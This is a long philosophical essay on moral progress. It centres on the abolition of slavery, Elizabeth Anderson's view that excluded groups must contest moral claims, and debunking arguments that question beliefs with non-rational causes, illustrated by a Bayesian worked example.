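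The LessWrong essay *Value evolution*, by Phil Goetz, makes the more radical claim that there can be no evidence of moral improvement. Goetz challenges readers to describe a society that believed for a hundred years that its ancestors had better values, yet did not adopt those values. A commenter points out that the ancient Greeks believed in moral decline. Another replies that the Greeks may have thought their ancestors lived up to the same values better. Goetz is right that approving of one's own values is no evidence for them, but this does not rule out other evidence. The experience of people who have lived under both systems, such as freed slaves, seems an obvious candidate.

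The economist Robin Hanson worries that values have stopped adapting. He argues that the world's cultures have become much more alike and war and famine now eliminate fewer unsuccessful ones. With less selection and faster change, values drift, and he takes very low birth rates as a sign that the drift is harmful. If he is right, some changes people now celebrate as progress are closer to accidents.

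### If human labour lost its value

These theories have different implications for a future in which machines do nearly all the work. On Wood's reading, Marx traced freedom of contract and equal rights to a system in which employers buy labour from workers. If nobody needed to buy labour, that support for equality would disappear, and a new standard would presumably develop to suit whoever controlled the machines. By Wood's test, the new arrangement could be just even if most people had no say in it. Engels's example of theft suggests a better result, but only if the machines' products were shared so widely that people had no reason to steal and class divisions had disappeared.

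Wills would judge the change by how it affected people's abilities and control over their lives. Losing a dull job might help them, since labour in her sense includes any purposeful activity, paid or not, but losing control of the economy would seriously harm them. Jaeggi's theory implies that people could learn from the crisis or ignore it, but it does not show which is more likely.

Railton's and Joshua Cohen's accounts give the most reason for concern. Slaves could put pressure on their owners partly because the owners needed their work, and rulers have often made concessions to people they needed as soldiers. If machines replaced both workers and soldiers, a ruling group would lose much less by frustrating everyone else's interests. The injustice would be just as great, but it would do less to bring the system down. This is already true of the treatment of farm animals, since they cannot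 organise a revolt.

On Morris's account, equality would last only if it suited the new way of producing things, and farming societies show that inequality can suit an economy for thousands of years. Hanson's account suggests that abundance could weaken selection further and let values drift more, unless competition between groups or machines revived selection.

### Reflection outside any economy

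Engels would have expected little from attempts to think about morality apart from any society. Dühring had tried something similar when he imagined two people without nationality, class, religion or sex, and declared their wills completely equal. Engels objected that a philosopher who does this fills in the details with his own ideas, which come mostly from the society around him. Dühring then allowed exceptions for people who were superstitious or had something of the beast in them. Engels pointed out that a Russian general who had ordered a massacre in Central Asia in 1873 could have defended himself in the same terms. The voter of 1750 could likewise accept that all men were equal and make an exception for Africans.

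But people can hold ideas that do not suit their class. Engels worked for about twenty years in his family's cotton business and still condemned the morality of mill owners. An idealized reflector could also learn where his ideas came from and how later economies worked, neither of which the real voter could do. On Wood's reading, this knowledge would still give him no standard of justice outside his own economy, though it could show him what was good for people. He could apply Wills's standard more easily than anyone living at the time, since an action's effects on human development are often clear only in hindsight. Jaeggi's theory is less favourable to him, because he would have no crises to learn from unless the procedure supplied them.

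*Value evolution* predicts that a superintelligent AI would never reach reflective equilibrium, because each discovery would make it reconsider its earlier beliefs. A commenter answers that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from people's present values and is not a forecast of how values will change. If so, freedom from economic pressure is an advantage, since a voter's dividends would no longer influence him.

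It would also remove the pressure that Railton and Joshua Cohen describe. Railton's fully informed people would know what slavery did to the enslaved, but he uses them to define each person's own interests, and concern for everyone's interests has to be added separately. A voter who, like the clerk, gave no weight to Africans' suffering would only read about the revolts that made slavery costly for his contemporaries.

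## Can reflection replace the voices of people who were excluded?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson would not expect reading about the revolts to be enough. In lectures and papers from 2014 to 2016, she argued that people with power over others are bad at recognising the injustices they benefit from, and that resistance by the oppressed can correct this but more thinking does not. If she is right, the voter of 1750 could reflect for a very long time without rejecting slavery, or could reject it and still misjudge what he owed the slaves.

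### Anderson's argument

Anderson thinks that what people owe each other depends on which rules everyone could accept. She explains in an interview, the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), that this makes moral inquiry partly empirical, since philosophers are a small and unrepresentative group and cannot tell from an armchair what other people can accept. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

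1. People who have power over others, and do not have to answer to them, find it very hard to tell what is right from what they want.
2. They therefore bend the facts or the principles to suit themselves, often without realising it.
3. When they think further, they use the same biased judgement, so thinking alone does not reliably correct it.
4. They start to reason seriously only when resistance stops them from carrying on as usual.
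5. The oppressed have to take part in this resistance, because they know their own situation best and can show by their actions what they are capable of.
6. So moral conclusions deserve more trust if the oppressed have helped to contest them.

Anderson compares this to a medical trial in which doctors don't know which patients received the drug. The trial can still produce a wrong result, but it is more reliable than the doctors' impressions. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson adds that judging a moral change by the process behind it avoids begging the question, because one can have grounds for calling abolition progress without first assuming that slavery was wrong.

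The third step is the threat to idealized reflection. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Anderson argued that the golden rule and human equality before God settled little in the American debate over slavery, because people disagreed about how to apply them. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, since the white people on both sides shared authoritarian, biblical and racist premises. She also distrusts intuitions about imaginary cases, which she calls "simulated deliberation". People often regret real decisions they considered carefully, and she thinks they are even less reliable about choices they never expect to face.

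Her main example is the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who wrote that slavery violated human rights but wanted to end it gradually. Agnes Tam recounts in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that Condorcet imagined slaves freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge. He also imagined that their masters, who had raped and tortured them, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Under his plan, most children born into slavery would have waited decades for their freedom. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, arguing that any delay would continue to violate their rights.

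Anderson finds a similar bias among white abolitionists after emancipation. Many former slaves refused to work long hours and grew food for their families instead of sugar. White observers attributed this to laziness, although they admired white people for being independent and working for themselves. Drawing on the cases of Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, Anderson argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) that former slaves who contested the terms of their work won more freedom than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them.

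### How far the evidence goes

Anderson draws a general conclusion from a few cases, nearly all about slavery or race. Tam argues that one of the most important, the British campaign of 1787 to 1807, does not fit that conclusion. Most of those who founded its societies, signed its petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons. Former slaves such as Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano formed the Sons of Africa, but they were a small minority. Slave revolts also began long before the campaign, so they cannot by themselves explain what was different about those twenty years. According to 80,000 Hours, Brown finds that lasting moral advocacy against slavery arose only once.

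Tam also disputes the diagnosis. Like Brown, she thinks most Britons already knew the trade was wrong and put up with it because everyone around them did. Its defenders in Parliament mostly talked about British commerce and avoided the moral question. She thinks the remedy was to persuade Britons that the trade dishonoured their nation, a view close to Appiah's theory. Anderson's counterexample is John Newton, the slave-ship captain. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises her account, on which he had no scruples until abolitionists challenged the trade. Tam replies that he may have changed his mind earlier and kept quiet until 1788. In any case, Newton had made his living from the trade, so his example is poor evidence of what the public thought.

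These objections defeat the claim that a society can only correct an injustice if its victims take an equal part, but more of Anderson's case survives than Tam suggests. Condorcet concluded that slavery was wrong without any slave forcing him to, but he misjudged how soon it should end and on what terms. Parliament made much the same mistake in 1833, when it turned slaves into apprentices and compensated their owners. These cases suggest that outsiders who reflect on an institution are better at recognising that it is wrong than at working out what its victims are entitled to.

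Anderson says that when hundreds of thousands of people refuse to accept a rule, their refusal is strong evidence that not everyone can agree to it. But American slaveholders were also numerous and serious, and they went to war rather than risk losing slavery. She could answer that slaves were refusing to submit to power, while slaveholders were refusing to give it up. That is a good reply, but it relies on a moral judgement about which refusals count, so looking at the process doesn't entirely avoid the original question.

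### When concern for outsiders widens

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell agree with Anderson that inequality biases moral judgement, but they also think moral judgement depends heavily on how safe people feel. They compare human morality to some species of water flea, which grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators as they develop. The armour uses energy and slows the flea down, so a flea in safe water is better off without it. On their theory, people who grow up with infectious disease, scarcity and hostile neighbours tend to confine their moral concern to their own group. In safer conditions people can extend it to strangers, particularly if trade gives them a reason to cooperate.

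Buchanan and Powell therefore call an inclusive morality a "luxury good". It can become less inclusive again if harsh conditions return, or if powerful people spread the false belief that they have returned. Some of their evidence comes from experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, in which one person proposed how to split money with a stranger and both got nothing if the stranger refused. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. Buchanan and Powell also note that outbreaks of disease have often led to unusually harsh treatment of foreigners, and that widespread concern for slaves and animals appeared at roughly the same time as the rapid growth in productivity that began in eighteenth-century Britain.

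The timing fits many other theories too, including Haskell's. Security alone is not enough, since the slave merchants of Liverpool had plenty of it. Buchanan and Powell accept this and say that the abolitionists also needed a literate public, freedom of expression and a government that responded to opinion. *Butchering Benevolence* objects that if inclusive concern depends on comfort, it will fail under harsh conditions, where people need it most. The paper recommends institutions that would protect outsiders whether or not anyone sympathised with them.

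The theory implies that idealized reflection depends on people's sense of danger as well as their knowledge. If a man is hostile to foreigners because he wrongly believes they carry disease, learning the facts will help him. But a Jamaican planter had good reason to fear a slave revolt, and the facts might only frighten him more. He might reason better if he considered slavery as he would from a position of safety, but knowing more or thinking faster wouldn't give him that perspective.

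### Facts about their lives

When people who were excluded from a moral debate enter it, they can contribute facts, correction of other people's bias, new concepts and bargaining power. Idealized reflectors might be able to get some of these without their participation.

Facts look the easiest to replace. American slaveholders claimed that slaves were happier than wage labourers in the North, whose employers dismissed them whenever trade was bad. Anderson answers that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to ask for a master. An observer could have counted the escapes without interviewing any slaves, though he would still have been learning from their decisions to run.

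Some of the relevant facts did not exist yet because, as opponents of slavery had pointed out, slavery itself kept enslaved people from showing what they could do. Buchanan and Powell conclude that a society may have to reduce an injustice of this kind before people can see clearly how unjust it is. Condorcet was in roughly this position when he had to guess how freed slaves would behave, since nobody could check his guess until large numbers of slaves were free.

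Whether reflection could supply such facts depends on what "knowing more" includes. A reflector with every book and record available in 1750 would have had much evidence about slavery, most of it from people who owned or traded slaves. If he also knew what would happen in Jamaica after emancipation, he would not need to wait for it to be tried. Firth's ideal observer knows all of this by definition. An AI would have to predict the effects of emancipation, and could repeat Condorcet's mistake if it learned about slaves mainly from their masters' letters.

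### Correction of other people's bias

A person can know the facts without taking them seriously. Buchanan and Powell describe a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, from an aristocratic woman in France before the Revolution. She writes to her daughter as an affectionate grandmother, then mentions that after a tax protest in the nearby village the authorities broke the leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She approves because she thinks it will teach people not to throw stones in the governor's garden. She knew what had happened to her neighbours, but her rank seems to have prevented her from seeing them as people like herself.

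In *Resisting Empathy Bias with Pragmatist Ethics*, Kidder (2019) discusses evidence that people feel less empathy for someone merely because they place that person in a different group. Kidder argues that moral inquiry must therefore include a deliberate effort to empathise. In *The epistemology of justice*, Anderson also regards moral feelings as an important way to counteract bias. These views support the critics who doubt that Firth's observer, who has no emotions, would judge well.

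Black abolitionists corrected white ones in a way that facts and sympathy had not. White abolitionists tended to object to slavery because it was cruel and left slaves destitute, and they concluded that white people should pity and protect the slaves. Black abolitionists replied that they wanted political and legal rights. A kind person could know everything about the cruelty of slavery and still think of its victims as dependants.

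Anderson's own work gives some reason to think ideal reflectors could correct themselves in this way. They are usually said to have less bias by definition, but a procedure has to find a bias before it can remove it. Anderson found a double standard in Condorcet by comparing what he said about slaves with what he said about women, which took reading and thought but no uprising. Someone extrapolating Condorcet's values could have made the same comparison in his lifetime.

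It is less clear that the comparison would have moved the voter of 1750. Anderson could assume that a delay unacceptable for white women is unacceptable for black slaves too. A voter who believed in natural inferiority would have denied this until evidence changed his mind. The clerk could consistently deny it whatever the evidence. He would have no reason to reconsider until someone confronted him, and even then he might listen only because he had to.

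### New concepts

In *Making Space for Justice*, Michele Moody-Adams argues that social movements produce moral knowledge as well as political pressure. She holds that injustice is more than the absence of justice, and that people can only understand it by closely examining particular experiences of it. She concludes from these movements that justice requires "humane regard", which combines respect for people with compassion for their suffering. This requirement would explain why pity alone was not a satisfactory response to slavery. She thinks familiar moral theories, including utilitarian and Kantian ones, have never adequately accounted for parts of humane regard.

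Moody-Adams also describes how movements change language by naming injustices that had no name, finding words that connect a wrong to its causes and effects, and rejecting words that make an injustice look legitimate. Buchanan and Powell take the example of "sexual harassment" from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Before the term existed, a woman whose boss kept touching her could describe each incident but had no established way to say what kind of wrong it was. Other people could call it flirting or a personal quarrel. The concept let women explain the wrong and made it easier to organise against it.

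A man who has never experienced sexual harassment can still understand the concept. If someone had explained it to a fair-minded employer in 1950, he could probably have seen the point. Inventing the concept is harder than understanding it. An ideal reflector might know about every incident in every office and still not group them together, because there are countless ways to classify the same events. Women who were harassed had a practical reason to look for this pattern, and they could compare their experiences. A reflector with unlimited time might find it eventually, but it is hard to see what would lead him to that pattern rather than another.

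Sally Haslanger (2023) has a more radical reason for doubt. She argues that people build social values through their practices, and that these values can be objective even though people cannot discover them through theory alone. On her view, values are also path-dependent, meaning that where they end up depends on the order of earlier steps and on accidents along the way. The reflector might then arrive at different concepts, which would not necessarily be worse but might not include the one that history produced.

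This is a problem for recovering the concept, but not always for recovering the judgement. Someone with no general concept of sexual harassment could still condemn a boss as a bully for demanding sex from his secretary. But they would be more likely to miss less flagrant cases, and to see the flagrant ones as the faults of individual men.

### Bargaining power

Strikes and boycotts give employers and shopkeepers a reason to make concessions, but usually a financial one. In 212, the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to nearly all free men in the empire. Some historians think he did it to calm unrest, collect more tax or find more soldiers. Buchanan and Powell say that if so, the change was an improvement from a moral point of view but not moral progress in the fullest sense, because nobody's moral reasoning or feelings were involved.

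Ideal reflectors don't need this kind of pressure to reach a conclusion. They have no financial stake in slavery, and threats would make their reasoning worse. An extrapolation that gave more weight to those who could cause more trouble would favour the strong, including slaveholders, over the weak.

Anderson argues, though, that pressure often comes before reasoning. She says that white Southerners in the civil rights era were happy to discuss segregation indefinitely, as long as the discussion changed nothing. The discussion became serious only after boycotts and marches made segregation harder to maintain. In the French Caribbean and the American South, slaves ran away, broke tools and fought back until the authorities made some concessions, including free Saturday afternoons and the right to complain formally about abuse. The unrest pressured the authorities, but it also drew their attention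 to what the masters were doing. Reflection can do without the pressure only if something else makes people pay attention.

Bargaining power also affects whose values a procedure takes into account. Suppose the British government of 1750 had built a machine to extrapolate the values of its voters. The slaves in Jamaica could not have insisted on being included, and the voters might never have thought to include them.

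### Groups that cannot speak

Anderson wrote in 2015 that "the subordinated and oppressed must actively participate" in the struggle over moral claims. Taken literally, this rules out any progress in the treatment of animals, young children or future generations, because they cannot protest or boycott on their own behalf.

But there has been some progress in the treatment of animals and the most severely disabled people, who can't reward those who treat them well or retaliate against those who don't. Buchanan and Powell observe that developed countries widely ban blood sports and limit experiments on animals, and that some prohibit research on great apes altogether. These countries also spend considerable sums on reducing the fear and pain of animals at slaughter. Many countries pay to uphold the rights of severely disabled people even when budgets are tight.

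The philosopher Philip Kitcher, who explains moral progress largely by the benefits of wider cooperation, suggests that domestication brought animals into an enlarged society with humans. Buchanan and Powell find this unconvincing, because exploiting animals is still profitable. They think growing concern for animals is better explained by many people coming to believe that a creature's moral importance doesn't depend on whether it can help or harm them. Because the push for change came from humans rather than from the animals that suffered, it is good evidence that people can sometimes widen their concern without pressure from those they exclude.

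Anderson could instead claim only that people who can speak for themselves should do so, because others will probably get their interests wrong. Her evidence supports this weaker claim better than the stronger one. The weaker claim also allows advocacy by proxy, in which people outside a group campaign for it.

The British campaign against the slave trade succeeded with mostly other people speaking on behalf of the enslaved. In *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, Anthis and Anthis (2017) study it as a guide for the movement against animal farming. Animal campaigners already use similar methods. They show films of farms and laboratories, much as abolitionists circulated the diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, and they publicise research showing that animals feel pain and fear. They have also gained some bargaining power on the animals' behalf, because companies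 have responded to customers who want ethically produced goods.

Their record is uneven, however. Banning bear-baiting required no sacrifice from most people, but most people eat meat, and farmers still raise and kill animals on an enormous scale. Proxies also cannot easily replace correction by the victims. A black abolitionist could tell a white one that he had misunderstood what freedom meant, but a hen cannot tell a campaigner that a new cage design is no better than the old one. Researchers can partly make up for this by watching what animals do. If escapes were evidence that slaves were not content, an animal's efforts to get away are also evidence about its treatment.

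Future people do not even provide behaviour to observe. Environmental laws protect them, but such laws also benefit people alive now, so it's hard to tell how much of the support for them came from concern for the future. These groups cannot be included, so reflection by other people is not an inferior substitute for their inclusion.

Digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences of their own, would pose a different problem. Some could talk fluently about their interests, but their developers would have influenced what they said through training. If a system said it was content, that would be weak evidence, rather like a slave telling his master the same, and a complaint might be no more reliable. An observer could not simply rely on the system's behaviour, as one can with an animal, because training would have influenced that too.

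## Does a non-rational cause undermine the belief it produced?

When a slave told his master that he was content, his words were weak evidence, because fear would have led him to say so whether or not it was true. Moral beliefs with non-rational causes may be weak evidence for a similar reason. Most people today learned from parents and teachers that slavery is wrong, and that lesson goes back to a campaign whose success depended on party politics, national pride and the loss of the American colonies. If they would have been taught that slavery is wrong whether or not it is, it is not obvious that they are entitled to be so sure.

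### The case for ignoring origins

One answer is that the origin of a belief has nothing to do with its justification. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone came to hold a theory (the context of discovery) from what supports it (the context of justification). Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, explains that Reichenbach wrote his book in Istanbul in 1933, after losing his post in Berlin, apparently to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

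Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934 for two mistakes. One was to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, and so to deduce what "primitive" man must have done. The other was to suppose that the history of a science or an institution could replace an analysis of its structure. Philosophers now usually use the term for accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of how people came to believe it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward 2010) examines the traditional view that people commit the fallacy when they confuse Reichenbach's context of discovery with his context of justification.

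*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) describes a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose. Her motive does not make the position wrong, just as her courage would not make it right if she had taken it at the cost of campaign contributions. Similarly, Thomas Clarkson began writing about slavery to win a prize, but that did not make his arguments worse.

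### When origins matter

The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that her belief came entirely from such a pill should stop relying on that belief, even though it is true, because another pill could just as easily have convinced her that he won. She can then read a history of the battle and recover the belief on better grounds.

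Klement explains such cases by the reliability of the process that produced the belief. Someone with good eyesight who looks at a cat a few feet away in daylight will nearly always be right about where it is, so the origin of his belief is a reason to accept it. It is harder to argue from a belief's origin that the belief is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from one is no evidence that it is false. A belief's origin is evidence against it only if the process is wrong more often than right, like a teenager's policy of rejecting whatever his parents believe, and such processes are rare.

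Klement also describes a common argument that invites questions about where a belief came from. Someone might argue that nearly everybody condemns slavery, and that the best explanation is that they have recognised a moral truth. A critic can reply that social and economic changes explain the agreement better. This reply is not fallacious, because the original argument already relied on a claim about what caused the belief. But the reply does not show that slavery was acceptable.

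### The debunking argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form of an argument from a belief's origin to its lack of justification:

1. **Causal premise:** some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. **Epistemic premise:** that process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. **Conclusion:** the person's belief is unjustified.

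The causal premise must show more than that a belief has an irrelevant cause, because every belief has some. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this does not count against relativity. The argument works only if the off-track process excludes any influence that does track the truth. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. The disease would not undermine his belief if it only drew his attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or if it gave him the idea and he then found good reasons that kept him believing it.

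Applied to slavery, the argument would be that economic and political forces explain why people condemn it, that those forces do not track moral truth, and that the condemnation is therefore unjustified. The causal premise is doubtful for the British campaign, since most of the leading explanations leave some role for argument. In Brown's account, for example, the American Revolution drew attention to a conviction that many abolitionists already had, roughly as the disease might have done for Marx in the milder version of the story.

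The debunking argument works better against particular people. The clerk from the earlier table condemns the slave trade only because his neighbours do. If he learned this, he would have no grounds for his view until he found some. The shipowner's son is in a similar position, since selling the ships removed a bias without giving him a reason to condemn the trade, though he could find one by reading the surgeon's account. Most people today probably began like the clerk, by absorbing the opinions around them. If good reasons now sustain their belief, its childhood origin no longer undermines it.

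Defenders of slavery were at least as vulnerable to debunking. Kahane's examples of off-track thinking include a doting mother who would admire whatever her son did. A planter who would have defended owning slaves whatever the facts about Africans was reasoning in much the same way. But debunking his belief does not establish that slavery was wrong, because an off-track process can produce a true belief.

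Kahane adds that a belief can lack justification even when one is available. This distinction is less comforting for basic beliefs, where people eventually run out of reasons and rely on intuition. The squire turned against the trade because he already condemned torture. Asked why torture is wrong, he can say that it causes terrible pain, but he may be unable to say why pain is bad. A debunker who undermined that intuition would do much more damage than one who explained the rise of abolitionism.

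### What would make a cause off track?

Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, examines the main ways of stating the epistemic premise and finds that each relies on a disputed principle. One of these principles concerns sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. A person's belief that slavery is wrong would fail this test if her teachers would have taught her the same thing even had slavery been permissible.

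The sensitivity requirement is hard to apply to basic moral truths, because many philosophers think these are necessary, meaning they could not have been otherwise. British ships might never have carried captives chained in the hold, but given everything that happened on those ships, it seems impossible that the trade could have been harmless or fair. So "if the slave trade had not been wrong" describes an impossible situation. On the standard theory of such conditionals, every conditional about an impossible situation is true, so any belief in a necessary truth passes the test automatically, even one produced by a pill. The requirement also has a more general problem. If someone were a handless brain in a vat, fed illusions by a computer, she would still believe that she was not. Her belief that she is not one is therefore insensitive, so by this standard she does not know it, and it seems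 to follow that she does not know she has hands.

A belief is safe if the person could not easily have gone wrong by using a similar method. Necessary truths are a problem for this test too, but Srinivasan offers a way to handle them. Suppose someone correctly guesses that 236 plus 582 is 818. That answer could not have been false, but guessing could easily have led her to a different one. So we can ask whether the same method could easily have led her to believe the opposite of what she does.

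On this test, it matters whether abolition was contingent. If MacAskill is right that the campaign could easily have failed, a person who trusts her teachers might easily have learned that slavery was acceptable. Her belief that slavery is wrong would be much safer if industrial growth had been bound to turn opinion against slavery. But industrial growth is no more obviously a guide to moral truth than party politics is, which suggests that safety is not all that matters.

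People can also disagree about which method someone used. Srinivasan imagines a critic who tells her that she believes in feminism only because of her political education, and that a different education would have led her to reject it. She replies that her method was to reflect on women's experiences, with help from feminist theory, and that defenders of patriarchy use a worse one. The critic will say that her reply assumes feminism is true, but he also assumes something in dispute when he describes both sides as merely believing what they were taught. An abolitionist and a planter could have had the same argument about slavery.

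The remaining proposal is that a belief is off track if one can explain it without mentioning its truth. Gilbert Harman made this case against moral beliefs in general. One reply, similar to Joshua Cohen's, is that wrongness consists partly of natural facts, such as harm to human welfare, and that these facts helped to cause opposition to slavery. Others believe that moral truths cause nothing but deny that this undermines moral beliefs, since many philosophers think that mathematical truths cause nothing either. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) argues that an explanation of competent mathematical beliefs in terms of scientific causes alone would be incomplete and misleading, because people also recognise good reasons. The same might be true of moral beliefs.

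Prescott-Couch (2023), in *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, points out that this explanatory argument targets every belief that something is right or wrong, so a defender of slavery cannot use it only against abolitionists. The argument also fits badly with the claim that a particular moral belief is off track, because if there are no moral truths, there is nothing for a process to track.

Debunkers also face the problem that their own principles have histories. Srinivasan observes that philosophers who trained at Oxford in recent years are especially likely to accept the safety requirement. If a contingent education undermines a moral belief, it presumably undermines belief in the safety requirement too. The debunkers' conclusion may still be true, but by their own standard they cannot give anyone a reason to accept it.

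### Debunking a few beliefs or all of them

The best-known argument of this kind concerns evolution rather than history. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has deeply influenced people's values. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to do something, or wanted to harm its offspring, would have left few descendants. People value survival, care especially for their own children and return favours, as the theory would predict.

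Street thinks natural selection's influence on our values is a problem for realists. If they say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, then following evolved tendencies is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, and only a great coincidence would bring anyone to the truth. If they say instead that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths, Street replies that there is a simpler scientific explanation, since caring for one's children helps pass on one's genes whether or not it is good. She concludes that realism is false, not that people should give up their values.

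A historical debunking argument challenges fewer beliefs than an evolutionary one. Evolution may explain why people have any sympathy for others, but human nature can hardly have evolved much between 1750 and 1850, so evolution alone cannot explain why a voter accepted the slave trade and his descendant abhorred it. The historical argument concerns only that difference, so we can still use most of our other moral beliefs to judge whether the voter or his descendant was right.

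An argument that discredits beliefs by pointing to their non-rational causes can be hard to limit to its intended targets. The philosopher Peter Singer suspects that common views about abortion and euthanasia are left over from two thousand years of Christianity. Kahane replies that Nietzsche would have said the same about Singer's utilitarianism. Nietzsche traced the values of equality and compassion to the resentment of the weak towards the strong, so his account would also cover much of what the abolitionists believed.

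Kahane thinks that debunking arguments work only if moral truth is independent of people's attitudes. Otherwise, there is no independent truth for a belief's cause to fail to track. But debunking arguments that appeal to historical causes may still challenge an anti-realist. On one view that Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge in reflective equilibrium that she has one. Someone who holds this view can still ask whether profit or imitation led people to beliefs that they would keep after reflection. On this view, a cause is off track if reflection would not have led to the same belief, so whether the belief is justified largely depends on whether reflection would recover it.

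### A worked example

Probability theory shows how a non-rational cause affects the evidence. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that slavery is wrong, then learns that almost everyone condemns it. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her initial odds of 1 to 1 by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of such a consensus if slavery is wrong divided by the chance of it if slavery is not wrong. The percentages below are invented.

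| What she thinks produced the consensus | Chance of consensus if slavery is wrong | Chance of consensus if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her new confidence that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debate that usually favours the truth | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Either explanation, with equal probability | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Economic forces alone | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |

If economic forces would have produced the consensus with the same probability either way, it is no evidence, and she should not change her view. If she is unsure what produced it, it is weak evidence. The example only requires her to be uncertain, as someone can be uncertain about a sum even though its answer could not have been different. She does not have to imagine an impossible world in which slavery is harmless.

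Now suppose she reads the arguments. She thinks that arguments this strong, with replies this poor, would be nine times as likely to exist if slavery is wrong as if it is not. Even if the consensus gave her no evidence, her confidence rises from 50% to 90%. Srinivasan gives a similar example, in which Mary, who tells the truth half the time, says that Liz is in Hawaii. Mary's word is no evidence of where Liz is, but this hardly matters to someone who has just seen Liz in Oxford.

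Derek Parfit drew much the same conclusion about attitudes that have an evolutionary explanation. People would hold these attitudes even if they were unjustified, so the fact that people share them is no evidence for them, but they might still be justified. Kahane thinks this is too generous when only intuition supports an attitude. The student would be in that position if she had no arguments to read.

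### Contaminated tools

A determined debunker will ask why the arguments seem so strong to the student. If the economic forces that produced the consensus also shaped which arguments she finds convincing, these arguments would have impressed her whether or not slavery was wrong. In that case, the arguments also have a likelihood ratio of 1, and her credence returns to 50%.

Street gives a version of this reply. Her critics say that rational reflection can correct for evolution's influence on our values, as a compass and some steering can correct for the wind and tides. She answers that people can test their values only against their other values and the facts. If nearly all of those values are off track, reflection is like sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Kahane gives an example of how consistency can spread a mistake. A man spends all his time counting the blades of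 grass in his backyard, and a critic tells him that his own grass is nothing special, so he should count every blade in the world. The critic is right that the distinction is arbitrary, but counting grass is pointless anywhere. Similarly, if people's concern for their own families were groundless, using the golden rule to extend that concern to slaves would only spread the mistake.

That doubt applies equally to the planter's values, since evolution can also explain why he cares about his family and his profits. It therefore gives no reason to prefer his view. To favour him, the debunker needs a cause that undermines antislavery values but not the planter's, and economic history does not obviously supply one. The golden rule is far older than the Atlantic economy, and Gregory of Nyssa found an argument against slaveholding convincing long before the rise of industry, although Augustine did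 not share his conclusion.

Some of the arguments also depended on facts. Nobody needs modern values to see that the talents of Benezet's Black pupils were evidence against the claim that Black people were naturally inferior. The debunker's reply is more worrying for the judgement that the suffering of strangers matters as much as one's own. The clerk's old values did not include that judgement, and people who accept it may be unable to defend it without relying on something close to it.

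In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) offers a way to decide when such worries should change someone's mind. She imagines a reader who becomes convinced by some data that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell the reader that they subliminally primed half the participants to misread the data, but won't say which half. The reader cannot reasonably argue that she must have been in the unprimed half because pet therapy works and she believes it does. She has to set aside the belief and the evidence for it, and ask how likely she is to have made a mistake. The chance is about 50%, so she should be less confident.

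Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She rejects the stricter rule that they must revise it unless they can independently show that they are reliable. Nobody could meet that demand if everything were in doubt at once, so it would lead to general scepticism. Her own rule does not apply in that situation, because people who have set aside all their beliefs have no basis for judging whether they are mistaken.

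Vavova tests the rule on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, largely because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Vavova says he had reason to doubt his view because he thought the two schools were equally good. He could have kept it if he had learned that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by a charismatic professor.

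By this rule, the descendant of 1850 should ask whether his society was better placed to judge the slave trade than that of 1750, without assuming that the trade was wrong. His society had the testimony of former slaves, more evidence about the ships, and less money at stake in a trade that had been illegal for decades. But Britons of 1850 were also proud of abolition, which gave them a new motive for believing they had been right. On balance the comparison favours 1850, but it does not justify complete confidence.

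The rule also protects beliefs on which all of a person's other beliefs depend, which is less attractive. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose whole outlook rests on the distinction he learned at Oxford. He has no independent standpoint from which to doubt it, so her rule does not require him to revise it. The rule also would not require a slaveholder to revise his belief in natural hierarchy if his whole outlook rested on it. Few slaveholders can have been that consistent, since most also accepted Christian teachings that they could have used to question hierarchy.

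### Genealogical luck

Srinivasan thinks that anyone who keeps a belief after learning how contingent it is must consider her history lucky. She calls this genealogical luck, and it can be quite ordinary. William Paley, who died in 1805, believed that the apparent design in living things was evidence of a designer. People born after Darwin are lucky to know better. They can say so without embarrassment because they have good reason to think Paley would have agreed with them if he had seen Darwin's evidence.

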